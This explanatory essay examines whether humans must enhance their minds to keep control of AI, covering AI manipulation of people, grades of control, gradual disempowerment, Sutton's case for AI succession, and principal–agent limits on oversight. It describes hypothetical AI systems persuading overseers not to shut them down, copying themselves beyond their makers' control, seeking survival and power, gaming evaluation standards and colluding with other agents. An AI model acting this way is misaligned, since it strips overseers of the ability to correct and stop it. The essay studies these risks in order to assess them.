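# Whether Humans Should Enhance Their Minds to Keep Control of AI, and Whether AI Will Understand People Better Than They Understand Each Other

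## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people use perception, language or reasoning. As AI has become more capable, scientists, philosophers and technology executives have argued over how people can stay in charge of it. Some hold that people will have to become more intelligent, through drugs, genetic changes, brain implants or a merger with AI. A related worry is that AI systems may come to understand people better than people understand one another, and that the systems or their owners could use that understanding to manipulate people.

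The concern about controlling AI dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual task, including designing better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

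### Language models and agents

Most of the AI systems in this debate contain a language model, which is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. At sufficient scale, this ability lets it answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers make one. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units whose connections vary in strength. During "pre-training" they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or "weights", whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In "post-training" the developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they do not.

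No one ever writes down rules for the finished model to follow. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a chess program in Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Anyone who looks inside the program for an idea such as "control the centre of the board" will find only a vast set of numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, compares developers to parents in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview. He says developers can reward, punish and set an example, but cannot change a model's behaviour by editing a few lines of code, as they could with ordinary software.

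An AI agent is a language model with extra software that lets it plan, pursue a goal and act. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, it can carry out a job. It breaks the job into steps, searches the web, runs programs or sends messages, checks the results and continues. Agents matter a lot for the question of control because their mistakes or unwanted aims turn into actions without a person having to carry them out.

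In late 2026 AI is advancing fast in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks this progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers the abilities of public models that are relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. AI systems do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

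### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This closely follows the definition given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the term. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy" and recommends that researchers ask about specific tasks instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts reserve the word for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The choice of definition affects how far people would have to raise their own abilities to keep up.

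Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity, intend. It is easy to confuse with control. A system that has exactly the goals its makers intend is aligned, but they do not control it if it is so powerful that they could not stop it if they changed their minds. Operators can also control a misaligned system, as long as they can reliably catch it and switch it off. Hinton sees alignment as the only hope. Hinton argues that a superintelligent AI will be able to wipe people out, so its makers have to ensure that it does not want to, and "we don't know how to do that".

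### The enhancement argument

The case for enhancing human minds in order to stay in charge of AI has this form:

1. Humans must keep control of AI. That is, they must retain a lasting ability to stop, correct and direct AI systems and to decide what those systems are for.
2. Humans will lose that control if the capability gap grows too wide. The capability gap is the difference in cognitive ability between an AI system and the people who are meant to control it.
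3. The capability gap is growing.
4. Human cognition can be raised far enough, and soon enough, to keep the gap from growing too wide.
5. Therefore humans should enhance their minds.

The physicist Stephen Hawking made nearly all of this argument in 2001. He told Highfield (2001), in an interview for the *Daily Telegraph*, that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, whereas changes to the human genetic code take about 18 years to show their effect. At that rate, computers would double in speed twelve times, becoming about 4,000 times faster, while one generation of altered children grew up. Hawking saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over". He thought genetic engineering could improve the human race, but slowly, so he also called for direct connections between brains and computers. *The Independent* reported that year that these connections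 were meant to keep computers as tools under human control.

The premise that humans must keep control is a value judgment, so someone could accept every factual claim in the list and still reject the conclusion because they see no good reason for humans to stay in control. The second premise assumes a threshold, but neither Hawking nor most later advocates have said where it lies. Amadori and colleagues report that nearly all experts who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to escape control unless someone first solves the alignment problem, because they think it could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. That view concerns an enormous gap between AI and humans, and leaves open what happens when the gap is modest. The fourth premise requires enhancement to be large enough and to arrive in time, and the argument fails if it does not do both.

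The argument also has an unstated premise, that no easier or safer method would keep people in control. If governments could slow the development of AI, or if engineers could align it reliably, people might keep control without changing their brains. Those who say that enhancement is the *only* way to remain in charge therefore have to show that the alternatives fail, which the five lines above do not do.

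Advocates of enhancement also differ on what it is supposed to achieve. The simplest goal is to make people clever enough to keep pace with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this is hopeless. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's website, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T.

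Yudkowsky and Soares still want human enhancement, but for another purpose. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they argue that present-day researchers cannot tell a real solution to the alignment problem from one that merely feels like a solution, much as alchemists could not tell that they were failing to make gold. Researchers "one or two steps beyond" Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to. In *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's book, cognitive enhancement similarly reduces the danger from superintelligence by helping people tackle the problem of controlling it. This version requires only a weaker form of the fourth premise, since the enhanced researchers need only be good enough to solve a particular scientific problem. But it also requires a long delay, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the researchers would need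 years or decades, and that the race to build superintelligence would have to stop in the meantime.

Advocates of merging would instead join human and artificial intelligence so closely that the two act as one system, and the machine's abilities would then count on the human side of the comparison. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of using AI to augment the intellect, predicts that the rationale for such a fusion will grow stronger as narrow forms of superintelligent AI make people obsolete at one activity after another. It also acknowledges that the technical obstacles are large.

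### What an IQ score measures

Claims about enhancement often come in IQ points. Test makers convert raw marks on an intelligence test to a scale on which the average for the reference population is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average: take each person's distance from the average, square it, find the mean of the squares, and take the square root. If *x* is someone's raw mark, *m* the average mark and *s* the standard deviation of the marks, then

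IQ = 100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

IQ scores follow a bell curve fairly closely. About 68 per cent of people score between 85 and 115, and about 95 per cent between 70 and 130. About one person in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 above 145. A gain of 15 points would lift an average person above roughly 84 per cent of the population.

The IQ scale ranks people against other people. It has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. AI systems do not fit naturally on the scale, because a system may write software faster than any engineer yet fail a question that a child can answer. An IQ gain shows how far an enhanced person would move among humans, but not directly how much of the capability gap they would close. This is one reason evaluators prefer measures such as the time horizon.

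### The influence argument

The worry about psychology has fewer steps:

1. AI will model people better than people model each other.
2. Whoever models a person better can steer that person.
3. Therefore AI, or whoever runs it, could gain power over people through their own choices.

A "person model" is a set of inferences about someone, used to predict what they will think, feel or do. Everyone has rough person models of their friends and colleagues. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has given the best-known account of what might happen when machines build them. In a speech at Davos, which Spreaker carries as a podcast, he says the ability to "hack humans" equals biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data. A system with enough of all three could learn a person's political views, mental weaknesses and deepest fears. It could then predict, manipulate and eventually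 make that person's decisions. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he adds that a system which monitors the body around the clock could provide the best healthcare in history, but could equally support the worst dictatorships.

Harari compares AI's understanding of people with how well they know themselves, while the premise above compares it with how well they know each other. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. Harari also worries mainly about the government or company that owns the data, whereas Hinton worries about what the AI system itself might do.

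The two also differ over where the power would come from. Harari's system needs a detailed file on each individual, while Hinton thinks much of the skill could come from general reading. In remarks that MIT Sloan published, Hinton said AI models can learn how to manipulate people from "all the novels that ever were and everything Machiavelli ever wrote". TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* covers a similar, later warning from him. If general skill is enough, an AI system could be highly persuasive without any data about the person it is addressing, and laws that protect personal data would do little to stop it.

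The claim that a system able to model people can also steer them needs separate support, because being able to predict something does not always mean being able to influence it. A meteorologist can forecast a storm but cannot divert it. To steer someone, a system also needs a way to reach them and something it can say or do that would change their decision.

### What a correlation shows

Researchers who test how well a person or a program understands someone usually report a correlation coefficient, *r*, as do those who predict traits from DNA. The coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together. To calculate it, researchers express each person's two measurements as standard deviations above or below the average, multiply them, and take the mean of the products across the sample. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the measurements, plotted against each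 other, fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

Suppose a program reads people's messages and guesses how sociable they are, and its guesses correlate at 0.5 with the results of a personality questionnaire. People whom the program places two standard deviations above the average will, on average, score one standard deviation above it on the questionnaire. The square of the correlation, 0.25, is the share of the variation between people that the guesses account for. The typical error is still √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87 of a standard deviation, compared with 1 for someone who guesses "average" every time. On the IQ scale, that is 13 points instead of 15. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be very useful to an advertiser who wants to shift the average response of a million people, but the guesses are still a poor guide to any one person.

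### How the arguments connect

The influence argument includes one way a wide capability gap could end human control, a step missing from the enhancement argument. AI could persuade people to do what it wants, without robots or weapons. When asked on the One Decision podcast why people could not simply turn a dangerous AI off, Hinton replied that a more intelligent system would talk whoever was in charge of the switch out of using it. As he had put it earlier, AI systems that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

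Manipulation is one of several routes that writers on the subject describe. Amadori and colleagues also list escape, in which a system copies itself onto hardware its makers do not control, and reliance, in which people hand over so many decisions that they no longer dare to shut the system down. A system could use manipulation to help with both, for example by persuading its developers to give it more freedom or by making itself indispensable to the people who decide its future.

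Amadori and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects AI to surpass people at persuasion long before it surpasses them in general intelligence. If Altman is right, people could lose control early, while the overall capability gap was still fairly narrow, and how hard they were to persuade would matter more than how clever they were.

The remedy in one argument may even increase the danger in the other. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) treats brain implants as a possible countermeasure against AI, but warns that they may compromise the authenticity of a user's consent. An implant that lets a person think alongside a computer has to read that person's brain signals, which are among the data Harari's system would need.

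## What it means to remain masters of AI, and whether humans should

The enhancement argument begins with the claim that humans must keep control of AI. People who accept that claim can mean quite different things by "control", and some kinds are much harder to keep than others.

### Three grades of control

The least demanding grade of control is correction, which means that people can stop an AI system or change it when it goes wrong. Direction is more demanding, and means that people set the system's goals. The most demanding is endorsement, which means that people understand where AI is taking their society and approve of it. The enhancement argument requires only correction and direction. Endorsement requires more, because someone can set a system's goals without foreseeing what a world with millions of such systems will be like.

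People can have any of these without the others. If a misaligned system has a working off switch, people can correct it even though they don't direct it. An aligned system that is too powerful to stop follows their direction, but they can't correct it. People might also understand and approve of a society that AI runs well, yet have no way to change it if they later disapproved.

### A government that can still switch off its AI

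Imagine a government that relies on an AI system to draft its budget, balance the electricity grid and assign patients to hospitals. The system's advice has worked well for ten years. Officials no longer understand the reasoning behind it, and most of the staff who used to do this work have left. The prime minister has a switch that disconnects the system at once.

This government can stop the system but can hardly correct it, since officials cannot fix a mistake they do not notice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared this to ataxia, a nerve disorder in which a patient with healthy muscles may be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener wrote that people who cannot keep pace with a machine may likewise not know when to turn it off until it is too late.

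Using the switch also becomes more disruptive as the government relies more on the system. If disconnecting it would leave hospitals and power stations in chaos within hours, officials will hesitate to do so even when they suspect that something is wrong.

The government also has weak control over the system's goals. Suppose officials ask for shorter hospital waiting lists, and the system recommends changes that shorten them by discouraging sick people from applying. Officials would reject the plan if they understood it, but they see only that the lists are getting shorter. They chose the goal, but what happens to patients depends on how the system interprets it. Officials don't endorse the system's recommendations at all, unless trusting its good record counts as endorsement.

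Ministers already act on advice they cannot understand, from epidemiologists and central bankers for example. Other experts can check that advice, and an adviser can be replaced, so nobody thinks ministers have lost control. A government with several independent AI advisers, or with human specialists who could still test the AI's advice, would be in a similar position, but only if overseers less able than the system can do such checks at all.

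More intelligent officials might be better at noticing when to switch an AI off and at understanding its advice, so cognitive enhancement could help them correct the AI and decide whether to endorse what it recommends. It would not make them better at operating the off switch, and it would do little to reduce the dependence of hospitals and the power grid on AI.

### The case for keeping control

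In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that people would lose control of machines. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon surpass human abilities. He concluded that people should expect machines to take over at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought humans would still feel greatly humbled. He gave little argument that people ought to prevent machines from taking over.

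Wiener came closer to giving one. His main concern was speed. By 1960 a checkers program could learn, in 10 to 20 hours of play, to beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless.

He also warned that machines follow their instructions literally. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival. In both cases people set a goal that is a poor substitute for what they wanted.

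Wiener doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. This argument is weaker than his argument about speed, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, whereas an AI system gets its aims from training, which gives its makers at least a chance to shape them. Good was more hopeful in 1965, when he imagined a machine docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. But people would then have to trust the machine's own instructions for correcting it.

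Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the argument about power by comparing humans to gorillas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he notes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Humans cleared the gorillas' forests for their own purposes, without needing to hate them, and the gorillas could neither stop this nor understand it.

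The comparison shows how badly a less intelligent species can fare, but AI developers can shape what they build in a way that gorillas could not shape humans. Russell's proposal depends on this. He wants machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was about to make a mistake. Russell would therefore direct how machines are designed so that people can correct them later. He also fears that people who leave everything to machines will lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation. They could then be unable to endorse or reject its course, even if every machine obeyed them.

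In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes a limit on what anyone may build. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can remain a tool, but a system with all three at or above the level of the best humans would be more like a second species. Aguirre thinks people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict. Autonomy lagged behind the other two properties when he wrote, but the growth in time horizons since then suggests that it is catching up.

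Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to impose strict liability on developers who combine the three properties. He thinks this is enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, though he concedes that the political will is missing. He thinks solving the alignment problem would not be enough, because a few companies could still absorb much of the economy, and a country might go to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

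Aguirre accepts that humanity might one day choose to give up correcting and directing AI, and build more sovereign systems that act as "wise and powerful benefactors". But it should do so only after it has the science and institutions to do it safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately endorses the decision.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Most of these warnings imagine a machine that people fail to restrain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system ever seized power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought and would fail if they neglected people for long.

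Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. Consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent of US economic output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of that output for over a century. If AI replaces human labour, most people lose their main source of income and bargaining power. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

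Competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to rivals that let AI decide faster. The winners can then use some of their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for anyone to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but make fewer and fewer important decisions. In the severe outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

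Every AI system in this story could have a working off switch and do what its owner wants, but each owner has a reason not to use the switch. People can therefore correct and direct each system without society endorsing the overall result. Once people have lost enough wealth and political influence, they also lose the power to correct the systems. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

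*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. The competitive pressure would ease if progress stalled, or if voters forced a halt while they still had influence.

Oil states offer a partial test of the claim about taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule, which fits the prediction that governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. But Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect people for a long time. Even an oil state, though, needs human soldiers, officials and engineers, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not.

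### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has begun to turn the aim of human control into rules for its own models. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, says he wants very advanced systems that "keep humanity in control" and mostly work on particular problems without a high degree of autonomy. In September 2026 the company opened a six-week public consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's one overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI.

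*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the code's provisions. A model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. It must not obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. When it works autonomously, it has an agreed stopping condition and needs new permission to continue past it. It must fail a task if it can succeed only by meaningfully violating the code.

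These rules mainly protect the ability to correct the models. Microsoft has the first say in directing them, because the code outranks the policies of businesses that build products on the models, and those policies outrank users' preferences. Users can therefore direct a model only within the limits set by Microsoft and the business whose product they are using. Giving auditors access could help people understand what the models are doing, but a code for one company's models cannot secure a society's endorsement of the whole course of AI.

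Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document on dangerous capabilities, has a similar gap. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The AI adviser in the example above answers honestly, would accept shutdown and does nothing to undermine human control, so the government could lose control of policy without anything happening that meets this definition.

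Microsoft is also not yet using the draft code in training, and as Hennis notes, the code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Competition of the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe could then test the code, since some customers may prefer a rival's model that completes the task.

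### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton thinks attempts to stay dominant over AI will fail. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he criticised technology executives for trying to keep AI "submissive", CNN reported. He argued that systems much more intelligent than people would get around any restraint as easily as an adult can bribe a small child with sweets. He expects capable agents to seek their own survival and more control, because both help with almost any other goal.

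A baby and its mother are the only case Hinton knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The baby gets its way because the mother cares about it. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He says most AI mothers would not want to remove that instinct from themselves, because they would not want people to die.

Under this plan, humans give up correcting the AI and continuing to direct it. They direct it only once, when they build the instinct into the system, and then depend on that instinct lasting. Hinton admits that he does not know how to do this technically. The comparison with a mother and baby also has a limit that matters to whether humans should endorse the plan. A baby can summon its mother by crying, but it does not decide where the family lives. Good parents expect their children to take over such decisions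 as they grow up, whereas humans might remain permanently dependent on AI.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image collection, spoke at the same conference and told CNN that she respectfully disagreed with Hinton. She thought he had framed the problem wrongly. She called for "human-centered AI" that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Her position requires that people be able to endorse what an AI does, as well as correct and direct it, since a person with agency has to be able to understand and refuse what a machine proposes.

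Li and Hinton disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Li spoke of a tool, which people can reasonably insist on controlling, while Hinton was discussing systems that are no longer just tools. Li shows why the future Hinton describes would be a loss, but she does not explain how people could avoid it if he is right that human dominance will not last. Altman has expressed another hope, that humans and AI will become one team whose members all care for one another, so that neither has to be the master.

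### Accepting AI successors

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Hinton. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he asked why people would want to keep greater beings subservient, and urged them to prepare for a handover. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that humanity has no single authority and no agreement about how to run the world, and that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. Sutton concludes that AI or AI-augmented people will inevitably succeed present-day humans. He thinks people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

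Two steps in Sutton's argument are open to doubt. Aguirre points out that governments have set limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and human bioengineering, so they can restrain technology without a single world authority. And the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power, which also depends on money, allies and law. Even if Sutton's forecast is right, that does not make the outcome good.

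Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who organises events on the subject, uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep creating new forms of value. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the danger of a civilisation with technological marvels but no conscious beings to enjoy them, like a Disneyland without children.

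Sutton would give up correction and direction, and his argument does not depend on people understanding what replaces them. Faggella would also give up both, but only after endorsement, because somebody has to judge whether the successor is worthy. That judgment would be extremely difficult, since researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines and a system seeking power would have a strong reason to appear worthy. If people judged wrongly, they would no longer be able to correct the mistake.

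### Whether mastery would wrong the machines

Another objection concerns the interests of the AI systems themselves. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, as a dog's do. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with the same morally relevant psychological and social properties as a human would deserve the same consideration, whatever it was made of. In later work they object to making such an AI cheerfully servile, and argue that its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to develop its own values. Steve Petersen defends the opposite view in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), arguing that if a robot truly wants to serve, its makers might not have wronged it by giving it that desire.

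Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and AI ethicist, argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should treat robots as servants they own. She argued that a robot's makers and owners should bear full responsibility for it because designers choose its abilities and goals. Treating it as a person, in her view, would divert time and concern from human beings and let companies shift blame on to their products. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she added that people can choose whether AI has moral status, and that they should not build machines to which they would owe duties. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, reports Suleyman's similar view that offering AI systems moral consideration would feed delusions and make people more dependent on them.

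Despite her title, Bryson agrees with the defenders of AI rights that people should not manufacture servants who have the moral status of people. They disagree about whether builders can reliably avoid doing so. Bryson's advice works if moral status depends on features that designers can recognise and leave out. But if consciousness can arise in a system without anyone intending or noticing it, people could follow her advice sincerely and still end up owning beings that they wrong.

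Bryson's position requires humans to keep the power both to correct AI systems and to direct them. If the moral-status objection is right, humans would lose much of their right to direct these systems, because a free being has some say over its own goals, but they would keep more of their right to correct them. Societies arrest people who endanger others, even though they do not own their citizens or choose their ambitions, and humans could claim the same right to stop a dangerous AI system. Stopping it might harm it less than prison harms a person, because its operators can save its weights and restart it later.

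## Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

The enhancement argument assumes that humans will lose control of AI if it becomes too much more capable than they are. The strictest version of this assumption is the parity premise, that people can control a system only if they are nearly as intelligent as it is. If that is true, people would have to keep raising their intelligence for as long as AI kept improving. Otherwise, they might need only a modest improvement, or none.

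The most obvious counterexamples are people who direct others who know more than they do, as ministers direct epidemiologists. Company directors dismiss chief executives who know the business much better than they do. A patient with no medical training can compare surgeons, ask for a second opinion and refuse the operation.

But the gap in these cases is mostly in training. A minister could probably have followed an epidemiologist's equations after a few years of study, and may judge better than the epidemiologist what parliament will pay for. A superintelligence would be better at all of these things, which is why Hinton used the example of a mother and her baby instead. The everyday examples show that people can control someone who knows much more than they do, but not that the same methods would work on a system that is better at nearly everything.

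Near-equal intelligence does not guarantee control either. Roman guards killed several of the emperors they were supposed to protect. They did not need to be more intelligent than the emperor, because they were armed and close to him.

### The principal–agent problem

Economists study delegation as the principal–agent problem. The principal is the person who wants something done, and the agent is the human or machine that does it for them. The two may have different goals, and the agent usually knows more.

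Hidden information is what the agent knew before it was chosen and the principal did not. A surgeon knows how often his operations go wrong, but a new patient may not. Patients who cannot tell good surgeons from bad ones may end up with the bad ones, which economists call adverse selection. Hidden action is what the agent does unobserved once it has the job, and it leads to the problem economists call moral hazard. For example, a builder can save money on wiring that the owner will never see behind the plaster.

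*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies both ideas to AI. Developers may misjudge a system's abilities when they give it a task, and they may be unable to observe its internal operations while it works. Alignment can therefore fail even if they specify the system's objective perfectly.

The usual remedies are monitoring and incentives, and each depends on the other. Suppose an agent saves an amount *c* by doing a job badly, the principal notices bad work with probability *p*, and an agent who is caught loses *L*. A self-interested agent who doesn't mind risk will do the job properly if

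*p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

Suppose a builder can save £1,000 by doing the wiring badly. If an inspector catches one bad job in four, the builder must stand to lose at least £4,000 before honesty pays. If the inspector catches only one in a thousand, the builder must stand to lose £1 million, which he probably does not have. The owner could instead pay him so well that he fears losing the work. Economists call the extra pay an agency rent.

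The capability gap matters in this model because it lowers *p*. The more capable an agent is than its principal, the more easily it can pass off bad work as good. But *p* also depends on the work, since some results are easy to check no matter who produced them.

### Whether the economics applies to AI

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used this research to argue against a scenario by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems seek influence and game whatever standard people judge them by, until humans lose control completely. Hanson replied that economists had studied agency failures at length and that Christiano's fear did not fit their findings.

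Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that economics does not settle it. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents, and the disaster comes later, when they use their accumulated influence. Economists' models measure how much an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it. For example, agency rent would not include the harm done by an employee who buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer.

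Carlier and Davidson also report that economists have hardly studied agents who are cleverer than their principals. After an extensive search, which included asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was the weaker reasoner. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In an example from Russell's book, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it sets off a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist listing the agent's options in advance would leave out that reaction, so the model would show no danger.

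A commenter on the post objected that ordinary employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do, and that economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if it mattered a lot. The objection is fair for AI systems roughly as capable as people, but weaker for a superintelligence, because an employer can guess most of what a dishonest employee might try by imagining what she would do in his place.

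In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. He thinks Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI agents. Carlier and Davidson think contracts with AI could be enforceable while AI is about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce them. They add that if enforcement failed, people would promptly stop using AI. But people would have to notice the failure first, and a government that can no longer run its hospitals without AI could not simply stop using it.

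### What makes the human cases work

Ministers, directors and patients get a lot of help that does not depend on their own intelligence, partly because their agents are human. A director can suspect that a chief executive is exaggerating because she knows how ambition and embarrassment affect people. Language models learn from human writing and can seem familiar in conversation, but that familiarity is a poor guide to what they will do in circumstances no human has faced.

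Human agents also have something to lose. A surgeon who lies to patients can lose his licence, income and freedom. In *Governing AI Agents*, a legal study of this problem, Kolt (2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Developers could perhaps make an AI system care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, and no reward or penalty will give an agent an ability it lacks.

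More recent work tries to adapt contracts to AI. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) discusses several such models, including one in which users can end a service at any time if they dislike its performance. It also argues that a contract is an incentive only if it can affect what the agent chooses to do, and proposes measuring whether it does. The threat of dismissal might therefore influence some AI systems and have no effect on others.

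Developers have one advantage over employers, since they can shape an AI system's motivation. Another commenter on the post by Carlier and Davidson suggested that this motivation is the real "contract" with an AI, and that the contract enforces itself because the AI will tend to preserve its motivation. This works if training produces the motivation the developers intended, but the system will tend to preserve an unintended one too.

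Some legal controls on people can also be applied to AI. Courts cannot imprison a program, but they can fine the company that runs it. They also settle disputes about what a contract left out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that contracts between people are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete, and that the alignment problem has a similar structure. Judges can fill gaps in a contract because they share customs with the people who signed it. Someone who gives an AI system a goal has to hope that the system fills the gaps as a judge would, because a court can rule only after the system has acted.

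Using rivals to check each other may be the method of control that carries over best to AI. An ambitious deputy can tell the board what the chief executive has hidden, and a second surgeon can say if an operation is unnecessary. Carlier and Davidson note that AI systems are much easier to copy than skilled workers, so competition between them could be fierce and their rents low. But a second opinion from a copy of the same system adds little, because the copy probably has the same faults. Competing systems could also collude, a risk that Kolt raises about agents that appoint other agents. Rivals also don't help if the agent has persuaded the principal not to check its work.

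### Why checking can be easier than producing

A principal who cannot match an agent's reasoning may still be able to check its results. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 8,051. Anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to check the answer.

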